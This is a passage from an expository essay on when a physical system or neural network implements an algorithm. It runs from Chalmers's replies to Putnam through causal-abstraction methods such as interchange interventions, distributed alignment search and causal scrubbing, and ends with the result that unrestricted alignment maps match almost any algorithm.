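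His proof again covered only the inputs that actually arrived. Chalmers repaired it by adding an *input memory*, a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. Because the memory records the full input history, we can map each history to the state the automaton would have reached after it. After another input, the new history maps to the correct next state. If the system also has a dial to supply any states that no history reaches, it implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour as its own.

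The construction works on an adder too. Suppose a machine receives two-digit numbers one column at a time, starting from the right. It keeps a log of the digits it has received and has a stored answer for every possible log. For 48 + 39 it receives 8 and 9, finds the entry for "8, 9" and prints 7. Then it receives 4 and 3, finds the entry for "8, 9, 4, 3" and prints 8 to the left of the 7. There are 10,101 possible logs, of which 1 is empty, 100 have one column and 10,000 have two.

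Another automaton has only two states, "carry 0" and "carry 1". We map the empty log to "carry 0", and every other log to the carry that the column method would have at that point. Of the 100 logs with one column, 45 map to "carry 1". Under this map, the machine implements the carrying automaton, including its counterfactuals. If we stop the machine halfway through 23 + 34 and replace its log "3, 4" with "8, 9", it prints 67 instead of 57, just as the column adder does when we change its carry. But the machine still gets its answers from a table, and whoever wrote the map worked out the carries.

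Chalmers described two devices that print zero whatever number they receive. Only the second tests whether the number is prime before printing. If the first device is given a dial and an input memory, it also implements the prime-testing automaton. Chalmers called this "quite counterintuitive" but accepted that it follows from the definition. He also suspected that Block's conversation machine would implement any automaton that converses in the same way.

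One could object that the memory plays no part in producing those zeros. Chalmers considered requiring each state to be causally relevant to the output, but the genuine prime-tester's calculations don't affect its output either. The objection doesn't apply to the logging adder, since it uses its log to find every answer.

### Automata with separate parts

Chalmers attributed the problem to treating each state as a single unstructured item. "Carry 1" was a label for a group of logs. In a real column adder, the carry and the digits are in separate places, and each can change without the rest. He therefore introduced *combinatorial-state automata*, whose states are lists of components. Each component has a rule that determines its next value from the current components and the input. To implement such an automaton, a system must have a distinct physical region for each component, and the rules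 must hold for every combination of component values.

Suppose we describe the column adder by two components, the digit it has just written and the carry. After the right-hand column of 48 + 39, these are 7 and 1. We must be able to change the carry to 0 without changing the 7, and the machine must then finish with 77. The logging adder fails this test because we read both components from the same log, so they don't have separate regions.

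We could give the system a separate copy of the log for each component, but this wouldn't work if the copies disagreed. The next digit should then depend on the carry in the other copy, but each copy only adds the latest input to its own history. To get every combination right by recording alone, each component would have to store the contents of all the others at every step. A system with three components would triple in size at each step, making it about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers concluded that no physically realistic system could pass the test in this way.

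This is a strong reply to Putnam, but Chalmers thought it was incomplete. The ever-growing recorder still meets his definition, although he judged that it doesn't really run the computation. He suggested requiring a uniform mechanism behind each rule instead of a collection of special cases, but left the details open. Shagrir (2012) argues in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that component structure has another limit, because stricter theories of implementation still allow one system to implement several complex automata at once. Chalmers accepted this possibility, and thought that a computer running two sufficiently advanced AI programs might have two minds. The question of which algorithm a network runs may therefore have more than one correct answer.

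The requirement of distinct regions also excludes some systems that seem to be valid implementations. A computer with virtual memory, for example, moves a value from place to place as space becomes free, so no fixed region holds it. Chalmers conceded that a looser condition might be enough. But the parts must still be independent in some way. Otherwise we could define "the carry is 1" as the set of total states in which we want the carry to be 1, and the parts would again be only labels.

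This choice is difficult for neural networks because, as Davies noted, they may have no single state for each piece of information. Requiring separate neurons for the carry and the digit may exclude networks that carry without them. But Geiger and colleagues report that if any function of all the activations can count as a component, then under minimal conditions every neural network implements every algorithm.

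### Functions and meanings

Other philosophers have tried to limit the map by looking at what a system is for. Gualtiero Piccinini developed the *mechanistic account*, on which something is a computer only if it is a mechanism with the function of processing states according to rules. The rules must be independent of the medium, so that voltages, beads or gears could all follow them. Ritchie and Piccinini (2018), in *Computational implementation*, begin from the ordinary judgement that digital computers compute and rocks don't. The mechanistic account supports this judgement, since a rock has no function of this kind. It also excludes planets for the same reason, which the causal condition did not.

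A drawback of this account is that it needs a theory of what gives something a function. If functions come from a designer or from a history of selection, an accidentally formed exact copy of a calculator would not compute. The account is also hard to apply to trained networks. Training selects a network for its outputs, which is a reason to say that a network trained to add has the function of adding, but it doesn't follow that any group of its neurons has the function of carrying digits.

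Even a complete description of a device's wiring can leave open which logical function it computes. For example, suppose an electronic device has two inputs, and its output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. If high means 1, the device computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high means 0, it computes OR, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 0.

*Semantic accounts* settle such cases by what the physical states represent. Oron Shagrir defends one in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, and Mark Sprevak argued in 2010 that computation requires representation. Michael Rescorla thinks that only some computations depend on what the states represent. For instance, a machine that prints "15" for 8 and 7 is adding if its users count in tens. For users who count in thirteens, "15" means eighteen, so the machine gives them the wrong total. In *Computational Implementation*,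 Rescorla treats physical realisation as a basic concept, like *cause* or *person*, that we can clarify but shouldn't expect to define in other terms.

Semantic accounts exclude the rock because its states don't represent anything. But they then have to explain why a state represents one thing and not another. Saying that a pattern of activations represents the carry because the network uses it as a carry is circular. Another explanation is that the system's surroundings, such as its users, determine what its states represent. But *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the physics of singling out a computation* argues that interaction with an environment can't physically select one computation from the many a system implements.

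On a more relaxed view, defended in *Computation in Context* (2024), a system implements a computation only relative to a way of regarding it that the context makes salient. *Who's afraid of unlimited pancomputationalism* compares this to counting, using the logician Gottlob Frege's example of a pile that is fifty-two if we count cards and one if we count decks. This doesn't make arithmetic trivial, because once we have said what to count, the number isn't up to us. Similarly, once we have said that high voltage means 1, the device computes AND. The comparison is less reassuring for the logging adder, because most of the work there was in choosing what to count as a carry.

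### Whether triviality does any harm

Schweizer keeps the simple mapping account and accepts that a bucket of water implements any computation, but he rejects computational sufficiency. Even if the bucket and the brain implement the same computation, it doesn't follow that the bucket thinks, because a mind must also take in real inputs, produce real behaviour and interact with the world in many ways. He suggests answering Putnam with "Yes, and so what?" and points out that engineers don't feel threatened by the bucket.

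He thinks some maps are far more useful for science than others, although in his view there is no deep answer to whether a system "really" implements a computation. In a computational model of a drinks machine, the inputs have to be actual coins and the outputs actual cans, and the states in between have to follow the causal path by which the coin releases the can. A model of the brain should likewise predict both what a person will say and what state the brain will enter next.

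This is a good defence of cognitive science against the bucket argument, but it mostly moves the difficulty elsewhere. Anyone who claims that a network carries digits when it adds still has to show that the carry lies on the causal path to the answer, which is close to what Chalmers wanted from a definition of implementation. Schweizer's version lets us accept such evidence without first agreeing on a definition. Its drawback is that two researchers with different purposes could settle on different algorithms for the same network without either necessarily being wrong.

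Aaronson proposed testing whether a process reduces the effort of computing. A commenter on *Why I think the Foundational Research Institute should rethink its approach*, a forum post about theories of consciousness, explains that a process contributes nothing to a computation if access to it doesn't help us solve the problem faster. A waterfall doesn't help us find chess moves, because we would have to work out the moves ourselves to read them off it. Another commenter replied that water can sometimes help, since Fernando and Sojakka used waves in water to help process inputs in 2003. The test excludes the rock and the wall, but the logging adder passes easily because it gives us the totals.

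Another, more direct defence of the counterfactual condition is to count how many automata it lets a system implement. A device with ten states and two possible inputs, whose meanings we keep fixed, has 20 combinations of state and input. Each combination could lead to any of the ten states, so there are 10²⁰ possible sets of rules. We could rewire the device to follow any of them, but as built it follows only one.

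We can relabel the device's ten states or merge several into one, but each way of doing so gives at most one automaton, because the device's transitions determine the rules. There are 102,247,563 ways to map ten states onto ten or fewer labels, so the device implements at most about one in a trillion of the automata with up to ten states.

Chalmers's results are consistent with this count, because a system with an input memory has vastly more states than the small automata it implements, and it can implement only a tiny fraction of the automata of its own size. The count answers Putnam to the extent of showing that a claim about implementation can be informative, since most such claims about a given device are false. It doesn't answer him for someone who wants each system to implement a single computation, because a hundred million candidates may remain, and the column adder and the log could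 both be among them. The count also starts from a device whose ten states are already distinct. A network's activations vary continuously, so a researcher has to decide how to divide them into states before counting them.

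## Testing for an algorithm by intervening on a network

A trained network has too many possible states to search them all for an algorithm, so researchers usually start with an algorithm that the network might be running. They propose which activations correspond to the algorithm's variables, then check whether the network and the algorithm respond alike to matching interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) offers a general theory of such comparisons as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside AI models. Like Chalmers's account, the theory treats implementation as shared causal structure, but it specifies which interventions must have matching effects on the network and the algorithm.

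### Translating between a network and an algorithm

A *causal model* is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that computes its value from other variables. Algorithms and neural networks can both be written as causal models. A network's variables are its inputs, activations and outputs. We run a model by starting from the inputs and applying the rules in order, and we intervene on a variable by replacing its rule with a constant. An interchange intervention runs the model on one input, the *base*, while fixing a variable to the value it takes on another input, the *source*.

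In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues use a task from psychology called hierarchical equality. A subject sees two pairs of things, such as two shapes and two faces, and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the items match within both pairs or within neither. Humans and chimpanzees can learn this task, but pigeons have not succeeded at it. Some researchers have argued that it requires a kind of symbolic processing that neural networks lack.

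The obvious algorithm is a small circuit. Its inputs A₁ and A₂ describe the shapes, and A₃ and A₄ describe the facial expressions, each coded as 0 or 1. The intermediate variable B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal, and 0 if they differ. B₂ does the same for A₃ and A₄. The output C is 1, meaning yes, if B₁ equals B₂.

To compare the circuit with a network, we need two translations. One, written τ, takes states of the network to states of the algorithm, and is what interpretability researchers call an alignment map. The other, written ω, takes interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. If L is the network, H the algorithm and *i* an intervention on the network, the requirement is

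τ(Run(L, *i*)) = Run(H, ω(*i*)).

On the left, we intervene on the network, let it run, and translate its final state. On the right, we translate the intervention, carry it out on the algorithm, and let the algorithm run. If both sides give the same state for every intervention that ω covers, the algorithm is an *exact transformation* of the network. Setting the inputs counts as an intervention, so the condition applies to ordinary runs too.

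*Constructive abstraction* is a stricter relation. Each algorithm variable must have its own, non-overlapping group of network variables, and its value must depend only on that group. Network variables outside all the groups are ignored. This resembles Chalmers's requirement that each component have a distinct physical region.

### A network that matches the circuit

Geiger and colleagues give a network that meets this condition. It has four inputs, two layers of four neurons, and one output. Every neuron applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The first layer computes

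- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁),
- h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

If x₁ and x₂ are equal, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If they differ, one of the two neurons is 1 and the other is 0. The sum h₁ + h₂ is therefore the size of the difference in the first pair, which we can call p, and h₃ + h₄ is the size of the difference in the second pair, q. The second layer computes

- k₁ = ReLU(p − q) and k₂ = ReLU(q − p),
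- k₃ = p and k₄ = q.

The output is y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄). We read y = 0 as yes and a positive y as no.

The two weights of 0.99 have to be negative. If both pairs differ, then p and q are both 1, k₁ and k₂ are 0, and the total is −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0. With weights of +0.99, the total would be +1.98 and the network would wrongly answer no. For inputs of 0 and 1, the network would also work without these two terms, but they help when both pairs differ by unequal amounts. With inputs 0, 3, 0 and 1, for example, p is 3 and q is 1, so k₁ + k₂ is 2. Subtracting 0.99 × 4 makes the total negative, so the network correctly answers yes. This fails only if one difference is more than 199 times as large as the other.

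The circuit's variables A₁ to A₄ match the network's four inputs, B₁ matches the neurons h₁ and h₂, B₂ matches h₃ and h₄, and C matches the output. B₁ is 1 when h₁ and h₂ are equal, and B₂ is 1 when h₃ and h₄ are equal. The network's second layer has no counterpart in the circuit. The table shows two ordinary runs, the base and the source, followed by an interchange intervention that sets h₁ and h₂ in the base run to their values from the source run.

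| | Base | Source | Base with h₁ and h₂ from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| Circuit: B₁, B₂ | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Circuit: C | 0 (no) | 0 (no) | 1 (yes) |
| Network: h₁ to h₄ | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Network: k₁ to k₄ | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Network: total before ReLU | 0.01 | 0.01 | −1.98 |
| Network: y | 0.01 (no) | 0.01 (no) | 0 (yes) |

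In the base input, the shapes match and the faces differ. In the source input, the shapes differ and the faces match, so the correct output for both is no. The intervention gives the circuit two differing pairs, so it outputs yes. The network also outputs yes under the intervention, although it output no in both ordinary runs.

With 16 possible inputs, there are 16 × 16 = 256 interventions of this kind on B₁, another 256 on B₂, and 16³ = 4,096 that replace both from separate sources. The network's output matches the circuit's on all of them. We don't need to try each one, because the second layer depends only on p and q, and each intervention gives p, q or both the values they have on the source inputs.

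The translation must be limited to neuron settings that some input can produce. Suppose we set h₁ and h₂ to 1 while the two faces match. The neurons are equal, so the rule for B₁ would translate this as "the shapes match", and the circuit would output yes. But p is now 2, so the network's output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means no. No input makes both neurons 1, since x₁ cannot be both larger and smaller than x₂. In their general theory, Geiger and colleagues therefore define the translation only for activations that some real input produces. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) also suggests that this restriction may be more natural for neural networks. The restriction is reasonable if we want to know how the network works in use, but a successful test then doesn't predict what the network would do in a state that no input produces.

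Ordinary runs alone would not be enough to identify the algorithm a network implements, as the three adders showed. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes networks trained on a small task with yes-or-no variables. Ordinary runs could not show which algorithm described these networks, and the intended algorithm gave wrong predictions for 52% of interventions on at most two variables.

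### A circuit with different parts

Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit, which computes the same function from the same four inputs. Its variable D₁, like B₁, is 1 if the shapes match. Its variable D₂ depends directly on all four inputs and is 1 if both pairs show the same relation. The output C copies D₂, so D₁ has no effect on the answer.

If we match D₁ with B₁ directly, the two circuits respond differently to the same intervention. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the second circuit has D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 0, and it outputs no. Changing D₁ to 0 leaves the output at no, whereas changing B₁ to 0 in the first circuit changes the output to yes. But we can redefine the variables by letting B₁ be D₁ and letting B₂ be 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal.

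| D₁ | D₂ | B₁ | B₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row gives a different combination of B₁ and B₂, so the new description loses no information. A one-to-one redescription like this is called a *translation*. To set B₁ to 0 under this description, we have to set D₁ to 0 and replace the rule for D₂ with one that gives 1 when the faces differ. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, that makes D₂ equal to 1 and the answer yes, as in the first circuit. The other interventions also agree. An algorithm is an *abstraction-under-translation* of a system if it is a constructive abstraction of the translated system.

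Geiger and colleagues propose that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of it. The second circuit meets this condition for the first circuit's algorithm, and they are inclined to accept this as implementation in a minimal sense, though they add that such a claim may not explain much. The translation supports their view because it lets us change either B₁ or B₂ without disturbing the other. For any question about what would happen if B₁ or B₂ were different, a definite operation on the second circuit produces the answer.

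A good reason to disagree is that the translation does part of the computing. The algorithm's last step compares B₁ with B₂, but the second circuit's last step only copies D₂. If we take a state of this circuit, work out B₁ and B₂, replace B₁ and translate back, we have to compare the new B₁ with the old B₂ ourselves to find the new D₂. The circuit then copies our result. This is like the adder that kept a log of its digits, where the author of the map had worked out the carries.

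The circuits also respond differently to damage. If B₁ sticks at 1, the first circuit gives the wrong answer for all eight inputs in which the shapes differ. If D₁ sticks at 1, the second circuit still gets all sixteen inputs right. By the standards that Evans and Davies applied to speakers, these are different ways of doing the task. The second circuit seems better described as finding the answer in one step and also recording whether the shapes match, without using that record.

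We can't avoid such cases by forbidding redescription altogether, because, as Davies noted, trained networks often don't store each piece of information in a separate place.

### Rotating the activations

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes AND, which is true only if both of its inputs are true. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are 0 or 1, and there are two neurons:

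- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂,
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 for the inputs (1, 1) and at most 1.28 for the other three input pairs, so the answers are always right. The proposed algorithm has one variable for each input and then combines those variables.

We can test it with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. If we replace the algorithm's first variable with its value from the source, both variables are true and the algorithm outputs "true". In the network, the neurons' values are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source. If we replace only h₁, we get (0.60, 0.94), whose sum is 1.54. The network then outputs "false", so the neurons don't match the variables.

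But the weights 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the two activations are the coordinates of the point (x₁, x₂) rotated by 20°. When we rotate the points back, the base is at (0, 1) and the source is at (1, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1), and rotating this forward again gives (0.60, 1.28). The sum is 1.88 and the network outputs "true". Each variable has its own direction in the space of activations, but the directions don't line up with individual neurons.

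This redescription does much less than the one that made the second circuit match the first. A rotation mixes the activations in fixed proportions, and the network still has to add them up and compare the total with 1.8. No rotation of D₁ and D₂ would make the second circuit match. Suppose only the shapes match on one input and only the faces match on another. D₂ is 0 on both. Replacing B₁ on either input with its value from the other must change the answer to yes, so D₂ has to rise both times. But if we swap a rotated coordinate between the two inputs, D₂ changes by equal and opposite amounts, so it can't rise on both. Allowing only rotations therefore excludes at least this case, while still allowing variables to be spread over several neurons.

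### Searching for the right rotation

With two neurons, we can find the rotation by inspection. But a layer of a language model may have thousands, and earlier researchers had to guess which groups of neurons to test. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that researchers who guess wrong can miss structure that is there. Geiger, Wu and colleagues developed distributed alignment search, which finds the rotation automatically.

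1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer of the network, and how many rotated coordinates to assign to each variable. The remaining coordinates are for everything the algorithm leaves out.
2. The program starts from some rotation, runs the network on a base and a source, and rotates both sets of activations.
3. It replaces the coordinates assigned to one variable in the base with those from the source, rotates back and lets the network finish its run.
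4. It carries out the same interchange on the algorithm, which gives the output the network should have produced.
5. It measures the difference between the two outputs and adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce it. The network's weights do not change.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 over many pairs of inputs, and the researcher then counts how often the outputs agree.

The adjustment uses gradient descent, as network training does, but changes only the alignment map. *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, a talk on these methods, describes a reverse procedure that builds an algorithm into a network by fixing the locations of the variables and training the network until its activations match the algorithm. Distributed alignment search instead looks for an algorithm that the network learned through ordinary training.

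Later work has extended the search. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) studied the language model Alpaca and replaced the hand-picked number of coordinates with a learned one. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the rotation more generally as a learnable, reversible function. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses the search to look for addition inside Llama.

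### Interchange-intervention accuracy

The usual measure of success is *interchange-intervention accuracy*:

accuracy = (interventions after which the network's output is the one the algorithm predicts) ÷ (interventions tried).

If the base and the source are always the same input, the interventions change nothing, and interchange intervention accuracy is just how often the network's output matches the algorithm's. When the inputs differ, it measures whether the proposed variables have the same effects in the network as in the algorithm.

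We have to compare the score with what a useless match would get. Suppose we match D₁ in the second circuit directly with B₁ in the first. Replacing D₁ never affects the second circuit's answer. In half of the 256 combinations of base and source, B₁ has the same value on both inputs, so replacing it doesn't change the first circuit's answer either, and the circuits agree. An idle variable therefore scores 50%. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), an early application to trained language networks, reduced this problem by focusing on pairs of inputs for which the intervention changes the output.

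Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied the search to hierarchical equality. They trained networks with three layers of 16 or 32 neurons, representing each object by a list of random numbers. The networks did the task perfectly, even with objects that were not in the training data. The researchers compared three algorithms that all give the right answer for every input. One computes both equality relations, as in the first circuit. Another computes only the relation in the left-hand pair, then does everything else in a final step. The last stores the identity of the first object and does all the computation in the final step.

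For each algorithm, the researchers compared the best rotation with two matches that use whole neurons. One was the best match found by searching groups of neighbouring neurons, and the other was the arrangement of neurons closest to the learned rotation. The scores below are for the first layer, using the best search setting in each case.

| Intermediate variables | After rotation | Search through neuron groups | Closest match to neurons |
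|---|---|---|---|
| Both equality relations | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Left equality relation only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

No group of neurons tested came close to matching the two relations, but after rotation the match was perfect. The search did not try every grouping, which is why the closest match could outscore it. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that no good grouping exists. The best score for both relations fell to 0.67 in the second layer and 0.53 in the third. One would expect this drop if the network had already begun to combine the relations into an answer.

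The contrast with the third algorithm is the most informative part of the result because it suggests that the search could not fit just anything. A rotation of 16 activations has 120 adjustable angles, and each setting's score is the best of three attempts, measured on the same examples that the program used to fit the angles. Yet with the same freedom, the search for the first object's identity did hardly better than chance. The researchers also looked for that identity within the coordinates for the left-hand relation, and the scores were at most 0.51. So the network seems to compute whether the two objects match, rather than keeping the objects themselves and comparing them later.

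The same check gave the opposite result for a language model. Geiger, Wu and colleagues took BERT, a 12-layer model, and a version of it trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. "He is in a taxi" implies "he is in a car", but adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction. The proposed algorithm checks whether the first word implies the second and whether there is a negation, and reverses the relation if there is. In the ninth layer, this algorithm scored 1.00 after rotation. Yet the researchers could also split the coordinates for the relation between the words into two parts, one for each word, and this split scored up to 0.98.

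They concluded that the apparent relation was really a stored pair of words. Replacing both words changes the output in the same way as replacing the relation between them, so the original test could not distinguish a stored relation from a stored pair. A perfect score therefore showed that the activations determined the relation, but not that the network had already computed it at that point.

### Imperfect matches and other tests

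Networks trained on realistic tasks rarely match a simple algorithm on every intervention. Instead of requiring perfect agreement, *approximate abstraction* measures how closely the network and the algorithm agree. This requires choosing how to compare two states, how often to sample each intervention, and how to summarise the results. Interchange-intervention accuracy scores each intervention 1 if the outputs are the same and 0 if they differ, then averages the scores. Another measure uses the largest disagreement instead. A network that matches the column method on all but one of 10,000 interventions scores 99.99% on the first measure but gets the worst possible score on the second. The average is adequate for describing how a network usually works, but someone relying on the description for safety may care more about the worst case.

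When a network matches an algorithm imperfectly, we also have to choose which algorithm to say it runs. Suppose a network behaves like the first circuit except that it treats one pair of different faces as a match. We could say that it runs the circuit's algorithm with an error, or we could write a new algorithm whose rule for B₂ includes the exception and say that the network runs that one perfectly. Under the strict definition, only the second description is correct. But Geiger and colleagues, writing on computational explanation, note that the first may explain more, because it lets us say that the network *misrepresented* the faces, which is impossible if every mistake becomes part of the algorithm.

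Even an accuracy of 100% does not establish an exact match. In a comparison of these methods on the Alignment Forum, a researcher called Erik explains that the full theory requires comparing every variable after an intervention, while the score depends only on outputs. Chalmers's device that always prints zero is an extreme example, since it scores 100% against the algorithm that tests for primes before printing zero. *PLOT* (2026), which proposes another way to locate variables in networks, likewise treats a high score as support for a match on the pairs tested, not as proof of a constructive abstraction.

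The AI safety organisation Redwood Research developed another way to use interventions, called *causal scrubbing*. Its paper *Causal Scrubbing* explains that a hypothesis about a network implies that one can replace certain activations without affecting the network's behaviour. In the network for the first circuit, for example, the neurons h₁ and h₂ are (1, 0) if the shapes are 1 and 0, and (0, 1) if they are 0 and 1. The circuit depends only on whether the shapes differ, so replacing either pair of neuron values with the other should leave the answer the same, and it does.

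An interchange test changes a variable of the algorithm and checks for the predicted change in the output. Causal scrubbing keeps all the algorithm's variables the same and checks that the output stays the same. It also randomly replaces the values of parts of the network that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. If one part influences the output along several paths, the method copies that part for each path so that each copy can take a value from a different input. Erik compares the two methods and concludes that each probably accepts some explanations that the other rejects. Causal scrubbing also compares only outputs, so it doesn't solve the problem of the device that prints zero.

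Both methods test a match that someone has already proposed. Distributed alignment search also looks for the match, and a search with enough options may succeed for the wrong reason. *Parasite Features* (2026) studies matches that arise through such spurious pathways. In an early check, Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran their search on networks with random weights, which had never learned hierarchical equality and answered correctly only half the time. In small networks, the search could not raise the interchange-intervention accuracy above chance. The accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16 numbers in the input, even though the networks had not learned an algorithm.

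## How intervention tests match too many algorithms

Partial matches in untrained networks are one sign that intervention tests match too many algorithms. A network can pass an interchange test because the alignment map does the computing, because several algorithms fit the network equally well, or because the map connects parts of the network that don't normally work together.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

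Distributed alignment search uses rotations by choice, since the general definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible alignment map, meaning one that never sends two different settings of the activations to the same place. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without a further restriction, testing with interchange interventions excludes almost nothing, because any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five conditions.

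1. One could list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts, and of digital images of a given size.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, and for every possible output, some setting of the activations makes the rest of the network produce that output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
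5. The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost certainly meet the second condition when their weights are random, if we ignore rounding. They also ran 1,280,000 inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. The third condition can fail in a language model with a large vocabulary, because some tokens may never be the most probable, but this seems to be rare in practice.

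The second condition does exclude some networks, including the hand-built one for hierarchical equality in the previous section. Its neurons h₁ and h₂ are both 0 whenever the two shapes match, whether both shapes are 1 or both are 0. No map, however complicated, can recover the first shape from that layer, so an algorithm that stores the first shape there can't match the network. The theorem applies only to networks that keep such information, even if they don't need it to produce the right output.

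### How the map supplies the answers

To illustrate the proof, suppose a network adds two-digit numbers by some unknown method, and we want to match one of its layers to the column method, which has a variable for the carry.

1. By the second condition, each of the 10,000 sums produces its own setting of the activations. We choose a map that gives each setting a new list of coordinates, so that any single coordinate is enough to identify the sum.
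2. We assign one coordinate to the carry. Its value for 48 + 39 counts as "carry 1", its value for 23 + 34 counts as "carry 0", and so on for every sum.
3. We run the network on 23 + 34 and replace the carry coordinate with its value from 48 + 39. One coordinate now identifies 48 + 39 while the others still identify 23 + 34. No ordinary run produces this mixture, so we are free to decide which activations it stands for.
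4. The mixture identifies both sums, so we can work out that the column method would output 67. By the third condition, some setting of the activations makes the network output 67. We define the map so that the mixture translates back into that setting.
5. We do the same for every other mixture. Small changes to a setting that gives 67 don't alter the output, so there are infinitely many settings to choose from. We never have to use one twice, and the map stays reversible.

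In a network with several layers, the proof repeats these steps at each layer that holds a variable, and the spare coordinates preserve the values from earlier layers.

The network now responds to every interchange as the column method predicts, whatever it was doing before. But we had to work out the answer for each of the 10,000 × 9,999 = 99,990,000 mixtures, so the map contains a table 9,999 times the size of the stored-answer adder's.

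A layer that preserves its whole input is an input memory in Chalmers's sense, and we read the carry from it as we do from the logging adder's log. Separate copies of the log failed Chalmers's stricter test because an intervention could make them differ. An unrestricted alignment map avoids this failure. Each new coordinate is in effect a full copy of the log, and when two copies differ, translating them back into activations puts the network in a state that already leads to the right answer.

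The theorem shows only that such a map exists. Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting. The proof doesn't guarantee that a search would find the map from a limited number of examples, or that the map would work on new inputs. They therefore ran experiments to see how much of the problem appears in practice.

### Matches in untrained networks

The experiments compared three kinds of map: a selection of whole neurons, a rotation, and a reversible neural network. The reversible network is trainable, and adding layers to it makes the map more complex.

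On the hierarchical equality task, the match with the algorithm that computes both relations was again much worse in the third layer when the map was a rotation. When the map was a ten-layer reversible network, the match was almost perfect in all three layers. The drop in the third layer may therefore show only where the relations become hard to find with a rotation, not where the network combines them.

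Sutter and colleagues then tried networks with random weights. With the most complex map, the best of five runs scored over 80% in the first layer, compared with about 50% for guessing. As they trained the networks, simpler maps reached high scores too.

One algorithm, the version that stores the first object's identity, stayed at about 50% even with the complex maps, although the theorem implies that a perfect match should exist if the conditions hold. The reason seems to be that the table is too large for the map to memorize. A map trained on only 1,000 interventions scored over 99% on those same interventions, but one trained on 1,280,000 never got above 55%, even on its own training examples. So the maps that researchers use can't match everything the theorem allows, but this limit comes from the capacity of the map and is little evidence about the network.

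The second task used Pythia, a family of language models with public weights from many stages of training. The model reads a short story that introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then says that Kristi gave something to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, and then outputs the other name.

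Only the two largest of the four model sizes tested, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learned the task. But when the map was a reversible network, the algorithm scored 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored close to 100% at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% only later in training. Rotations came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy.

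Under the strict definition, a model can't implement an algorithm for a task it can't do. The proof needs the fifth condition, that the network solves the task, because of ordinary runs, where we replace nothing. In these runs, the map translates the activations and then translates them straight back, which has no effect, so the network's own output must be right. But the interchange score leaves out ordinary runs. When the base and source differ, the output depends on where the map sends the mixture, and only the third condition matters for that. An untrained model doesn't reliably name the right person, but some setting of its activations makes it output "Juana" and another makes it output "Kristi", and a complex map can learn to choose between them.

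Researchers can catch these cases by also checking the model's ordinary answers. That check doesn't help with a model that gets the answers right by a different method, which is the more common worry.

The test sentences in the main experiment were new, but their names had also appeared in the map's training data. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested the map on separate sets of names, it failed on the untrained model with 410 million weights. On the fully trained version, the reversible network still scored 100% and a rotation did reasonably well. The map for the untrained model had probably learned facts about particular names, while the trained model represents something that applies to new ones. This difference gives some reason for optimism, but it comes from one task and one algorithm, and it doesn't show that a trained model uses the proposed algorithm rather than another method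 that works for any names.

One response is to allow only rotations, which are much too simple to contain a table of answers. But this assumes that networks store their variables along straight directions, and there is evidence that they don't always. Some language models, for example, represent the days of the week as points on a circle. Researchers who allow only rotations may therefore miss an algorithm that the network implements, but more complex maps may match one that it doesn't implement. "The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma" is named after this problem. It leans toward trusting the rotations in its Pythia experiment, because the scores followed the model's ability, but acknowledges that it can't justify this formally. The rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even they may have done part of the task.

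### Several algorithms in one network

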